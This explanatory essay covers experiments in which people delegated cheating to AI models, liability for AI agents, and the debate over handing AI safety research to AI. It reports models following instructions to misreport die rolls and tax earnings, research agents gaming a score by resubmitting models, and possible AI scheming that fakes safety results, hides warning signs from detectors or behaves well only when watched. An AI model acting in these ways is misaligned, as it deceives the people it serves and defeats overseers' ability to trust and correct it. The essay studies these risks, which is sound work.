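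People cheated most when they could get the benefit without spelling out a lie. Someone who turned the dial to profit never told the program to misreport anything. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same among the half who did.

The figure for the dial needs some caution, because moving it a single notch counted as cheating. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues measured how far the reports exceeded the true rolls. More people cheated by writing explicit rules than the researchers had expected, which suggests that delegation itself makes dishonesty easier, even when the instructions aren't vague.

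In a third study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no good evidence that participants asked for more from the AI than from the person. Some participants only hinted at cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

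When the instructions called for reporting a six for every die roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Many human agents reported honestly instead, although they lost money by refusing. The pattern was similar when participants had to declare earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

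Reminders about honesty helped, but in the die task three of the four models still usually cheated unless the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often, but the participants' behaviour is less likely to have changed.

People also delegated to avoid blame before AI existed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people who could appoint someone else to divide money tended to choose whoever would give away the least. The paper also reports that delegating to machines made people more cooperative in a different kind of game, so the effect of delegating depends on the situation.

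These experiments used tasks that anyone could do, and giving vague instructions was a choice. When the agent is far more capable than the person delegating, that person can often give it only a goal. A translator who tells an AI accountant to keep the tax as low as possible may not know the rules, or may be hinting that it should cheat. The instruction alone doesn't show whether the translator wanted a false return.

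### Liability without intentions

Many laws depend on what someone intended. If a company's AI agent deceives a customer, the company can say it never asked for deception, and a court can't easily establish that the agent intended anything. In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts judge AI systems by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. The people and companies that design or use the systems would be liable when a system fell short of that standard. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

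This rule would cover much of the cheating that Köbis and colleagues found. A court wouldn't have to find that someone who turned a dial to "maximize profit" meant the program to lie, because anyone could have foreseen that it would. The rule would also cover harm that benefits nobody, which a fiduciary duty largely doesn't.

An objective standard doesn't by itself decide how to divide liability between the user, the developer and any company in between. Tallinn and Ngo consider this more a question of politics and governance than a technical one. It may also be hard to say what a reasonable person would have done in a task no person could do. A court could instead ask whether the developer tested the system properly and whether the user ignored obvious warnings.

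### What remains of the tool view

Ownership and liability don't depend on who is more capable. A company that owns a model can alter it, sell access to it or withdraw it, however capable it is. The law can also hold people liable for work they could not have done themselves. A hospital may have to pay for a surgeon's mistake even if its managers have no surgical training.

A principal who insists on choosing every step for a much more capable system gets little more than their own ability allows, like a chess player who overrules a stronger program. A drill's maker can predict how people will use it, but no one can do the same for a general system. A maker usually answers for faults that appear in foreseeable use, and a user answers for misuse. This division becomes hard to apply when users can ask for almost anything and the system chooses how to do it.

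Suppose a translator tells an AI accountant only to keep the tax low, and it claims the translator's spare bedroom as an office when the room doesn't qualify. The translator could argue that the AI's developer should have prevented this, and the developer could reply that the translator should have read the return. The tax office can bill the translator without settling that dispute.

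## Should AI safety research itself be handed over to AI?

Bad AI safety research could leave nobody able to put things right, whereas after a bad tax return, the tax office can still bill someone and the client can hire a different accountant. A central part of safety research, called alignment research, looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI system that did this research badly could produce untrustworthy successors, and people might then have to rely on those successors to find the fault.

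AI already speeds up safety research that people direct and judge, for instance by running experiments and flagging suspicious behaviour. In a handover, AI systems would do nearly all the work, including building their successors, and would make strategic decisions such as when to train a more powerful model.

A company could drift into handing over its safety research without noticing. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, counts a company as having handed over once agents do most of its AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. His 2025 example is a researcher whose agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day. The researcher must press "approve" before the company uses the results, but even at one task a minute for eight hours, they could look at only 480, less than 5%, and would not know if the agents were faking safety results. In Aghion and Tirole's terms,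 the researcher keeps formal authority while the agents have real authority.

The reason to consider a handover is that safety will fall behind if AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on people. Lermen (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen also cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

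### What AI researchers achieved in August 2026

Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents could outperform human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, try to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

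A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. A method that raised a model from 60% to 90% on a test would score 75%, because it closed 30 of the missing 40 points. Chen and colleagues combined several tests for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall. They also kept one test hidden from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

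Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on the hidden tests and on larger models. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Starting the agents with a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

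The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check on general abilities was also loose, since the methods passed even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by up to 12 points.

A monitoring model caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model and hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents' reasoning still tends to reveal such plans, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

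In a part of the study that comes closer to a handover, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet's best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little work, but the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the researchers' capability index. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an AI could align a successor far more capable than itself.

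### Research without a score

All these results depended on somebody having built a test for each failure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have one, which leaves an agent with no test to improve against. The most important question is whether a powerful model would do serious harm if given the chance, and no developer can safely test that directly.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence and judge what it implies. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that people are systematically bad at some of these judgements, and that AI trained on people's feedback will be too. Their argument assumes that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Even then, these systems could produce a convincing safety assessment that is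 badly wrong.

One difficulty is combining the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. As an invented example, suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming would pass every test, and a scheming one would have a 30% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 6 in a million. But if all the tests depend on the same assumption, so that a model that passes one passes them all, the chance is still about 23%. A developer who treated these tests as independent would be far too confident, even if every paper was correct about its own result.

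Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in AI research than in human research, because the mistakes that survive training will tend to be ones that reviewers miss, including some that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Human science has survived plenty of bad judgement because later work corrected it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and the mistake did little harm before experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

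The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of judging. He is less confident about conceptual work, where researchers can't run experiments and have to rely on reasoning. His plan is to automate the empirical research first and use it to develop better ways of judging the rest. He also points out that the AI would only have to match the best human experts, which doesn't require a handover. People could keep evaluating its work and step in if they saw a problem.

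This order seems sensible, but the division is less clean than it sounds. Bowkis and colleagues note that an agent running a simple-looking experiment still decides which behaviour to look for and how to interpret the results. Carlsmith acknowledges that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, and *TASTE* reports that AI models are worse than experts at predicting which proposals an experienced researcher will prefer.

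### Three ways to hand over

Clymer thinks human researchers should aim to replace themselves safely, and leave AI to work out how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). He describes three strategies:

1. A single handover. The developer builds one AI system and leaves it to do everything else needed to create safe superintelligence. Clymer compares this to a chief executive who hires an experienced manager to run a whole project.
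2. A chain of handovers. The AI system only has to build a more capable successor and pass the work on to it. The successor can do the same. This is like hiring a recruiter, who finds either a manager or a better recruiter.
3. Deference to an adviser. The developer asks an AI system whether to trust that same system with one of the tasks above. The chief executive's equivalent is a credible friend who thinks they would be good at the job.

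An untrustworthy AI adviser might well recommend itself for the job, so Clymer would want it to research the question extensively, in a form that people could spot-check. Ideally, Clymer would combine the strategies.

Clymer judges a handover by comparing the AI with the people it would replace, who also make mistakes and sometimes leak secrets. The AI must be more capable than they are at everything the task involves, and more trustworthy. Developers could test capability by leaving a year of safety research out of an AI's training data and asking it to rediscover the results. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish, because an AI that behaves well in tests might not do so over years' worth of unsupervised work.

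A chain of handovers is attractive because no AI has to judge a successor much more capable than itself. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. Each handover nudges the ball, but if the nudge is small, the ball rolls back as the agents find and fix any errors. He doesn't know whether alignment works like this. Errors could instead accumulate, as they can when a principal's instructions pass through a long series of agents.

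### Deferring to the weakest AI that can do the job

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out what a handover would require in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), published by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They argue that as AI improves, developers who insist on making every decision themselves fall further behind those who don't. Beyond some level of capability, developers also can no longer restrain an AI that is working against them. Anyone who uses an AI that capable depends on its motives, whether or not they decided to trust it.

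Developers who are going to defer to AI still have some choice about which AI. Greenblatt and Stastny recommend one only slightly more capable than the job requires, which probably means about as capable as top human experts. A weaker AI is less likely to be scheming, and people can oversee its training more easily. It would also have more trouble seizing power and be less dangerous if stolen.

Greenblatt and Stastny don't think the extra speed of a more capable AI is a good reason to delay handing over safety research. An AI at the level of top experts might already run more than 30 times faster than a person. Preparing the handover would take people at least a few months and would probably be the slowest part. If a smarter AI proved necessary, the first one could study whether to defer to it. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that companies will keep building stronger systems while putting off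 the handover, because handing over sounds more frightening.

To take over safety research, an AI must not be scheming, and it must make a real effort to serve people's interests in huge, open-ended projects that nobody can check. It needs research skill and good judgement about strategy and philosophy, where feedback is poor. It also has to keep accepting correction from some group of people, who would retain long-term decisions such as how to govern the Earth. It must continue to meet these conditions through the equivalent of decades of human work, while learning more about its own situation. A handover this broad requires nearly total trust, because it covers almost any decision that might arise.

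The first AI doesn't have to be perfect if it is good enough to start a process in which each generation makes the next better aligned and wiser. Greenblatt and Stastny call this condition the "Basin of Good Deference", an idea close to Clymer's ball in a bowl. They are fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. They tentatively put the chance of success above 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over rivals.

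That estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because the essay mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming, which it considers a large part of the problem. The essay defends handover as the least bad option when time has nearly run out. It also says that a rushed handover would carry huge risks and that more time for safety work would be far better.

### A century of work in three months

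How much time a developer has depends partly on its rivals. A LessWrong writer trying to condense Greenblatt's reasoning imagined a responsible company three months ahead of a reckless competitor. The responsible company needs to build an AI powerful enough to deal with the competitor's, and doing this safely might take human researchers 25 to 125 years, which is 100 to 500 times as long as the company has.

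The writer thinks unsupervised AI could make up the difference. It might think 50 times faster than people, gain another factor of 10 to 20 from having 100,000 AI workers instead of 1,000 people, and gain another factor of 3 from working around the clock, for a total speed-up of at least 1,500 times. But if people had to understand and check the research, the writer guesses the speed-up might be only about 10 times, even with the help of methods such as debate. Twenty-five years of work would then take two and a half years, and the competitor needs only three months.

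Spending longer on training or testing also leaves less time to use the AI. The company might then need a more capable model to finish the work in time, and that model would take even longer to train and might be more likely to scheme. The writer therefore favours handing the research over to a weaker model early.

The numbers are guesses, and the writer warns that the conclusion depends on them. It depends especially on the three months. If an international agreement gave the company ten years instead, the work would take only 2.5 to 12.5 times as long as the time available, and the writer thinks supervised AI could speed it up by roughly that much. The argument therefore supports seeking more time at least as strongly as it supports handing over early. An early handover that failed would also remove any chance that governments would step in or that the competitor would fail by itself.

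### Hiring people better than oneself

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, rejects the common claim that every AI company's safety plan is to have AI do its alignment research. He thinks of AI systems that do research much as he thinks of new employees, and nobody would say that his plan for AI safety is to hire people and have them do the work. Because there is a lot of work to do, he wants to hire the most competent people he can, including people more competent than he is. Some may be disruptive, and others may produce work that looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it. He considers these risks more severe with AI, but he thinks people can manage them in a similar way.

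Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the comparison to an employee who comes in ten thousand copies, each thinking 50 times faster than everyone else. He asked what would happen if the organisation put some of the copies in charge of hiring. If they shared the founders' aims and were better at the job, the founders could retire early, but copies with different aims might hire others like themselves and eventually push the founders out.

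Shah replied that the head of Google is already in a similar position. Human employees also flatter their managers and misreport their work, and are often better than AI at not getting caught. He said he would be much more optimistic if those were the only problems. But he agreed that the evidence so far offers little reassurance about scheming, because the AI systems in question were not yet very capable.

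Shah's comparison works well for AI research that people still judge, but less well for a handover, after which people might depend entirely on other AI systems to assess the work and have no way to dismiss the ones in charge.

### Can any test justify a handover?

Yudkowsky doubts that people can find a good enough test. He asked Clymer how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could ever have grounds to trust an AI's arguments. He gave the example of a foundation that believes powerful AI is decades away and wants to train an AI that would tell it if this belief were groundless. The foundation has to train the AI on its own material, but whenever it holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who reassures them. An AI trained on those judgements would probably learn to reassure them too.

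Clymer answered that developers could train AI to imitate how people improve their opinions over time. They would check whether it responds to new evidence as the most reasonable people would, and then let it think for much longer than any person could. People would judge how the AI reasons on questions they understand instead of judging its final conclusions. But an AI could reason well during the test because it knew it was being watched. Clymer sees finding and preventing such pretence as the main task left for human researchers.

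Another critic thought the plan would fail at this point, because training an AI until its signs of scheming disappear may only teach it to hide them. A third participant suggested rejecting any model that shows these signs and training a new one by a different method. This should be safer than training against the signs, but a developer who rejects enough models may eventually accept a scheming one that the detector missed.

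Greenblatt and Stastny accept that any test will differ greatly from a real handover. When people trust others with tasks harder than any they have seen them perform, they usually have a long record of similar people doing similar work. No such record exists for AI systems that manage their own successors. Nobody has yet described a test that answers Yudkowsky's objection, though the objection doesn't prove that a handover could never be justified.

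### Keeping people in control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

What such an agreement would count as control matters a great deal. Clymer's researcher, who approves thousands of results a day without reading them, has only formal control. Greenblatt and Stastny's plan would also leave people in charge of long-term decisions, but people could enforce those decisions only if the AI remained willing to accept them. To keep real authority, people would have to limit AI research to a pace they can follow, in every country where a competitor might otherwise get ahead.

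Some researchers want to go further and pause AI development globally for a long time. Carlsmith describes this as roughly the view of the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky reviewed). They think AI can't safely do much to help with alignment until people have made radical progress on it, and that people would have to enhance their own abilities to make that progress. Carlsmith worries that such a pause would be very hard to achieve, and thinks it would be foolish to give up AI's help now.

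Carlsmith suggests timing any limited slowdown for what he calls a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but still unable to overpower humanity. Each month of delay could then be far more useful than it would be with weaker AI. He concedes that the sweet spot may be very short or may not exist, and that people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to develop AI quickly and stop just before it becomes too dangerous.

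An agreement like the one Burnham wants could make a slowdown easier by helping governments notice when a company is taking risks. But Britain's list of four subjects doesn't include a limit on the speed of AI development. Without one, a company with a three-month lead would still have only that long before its rival caught up.
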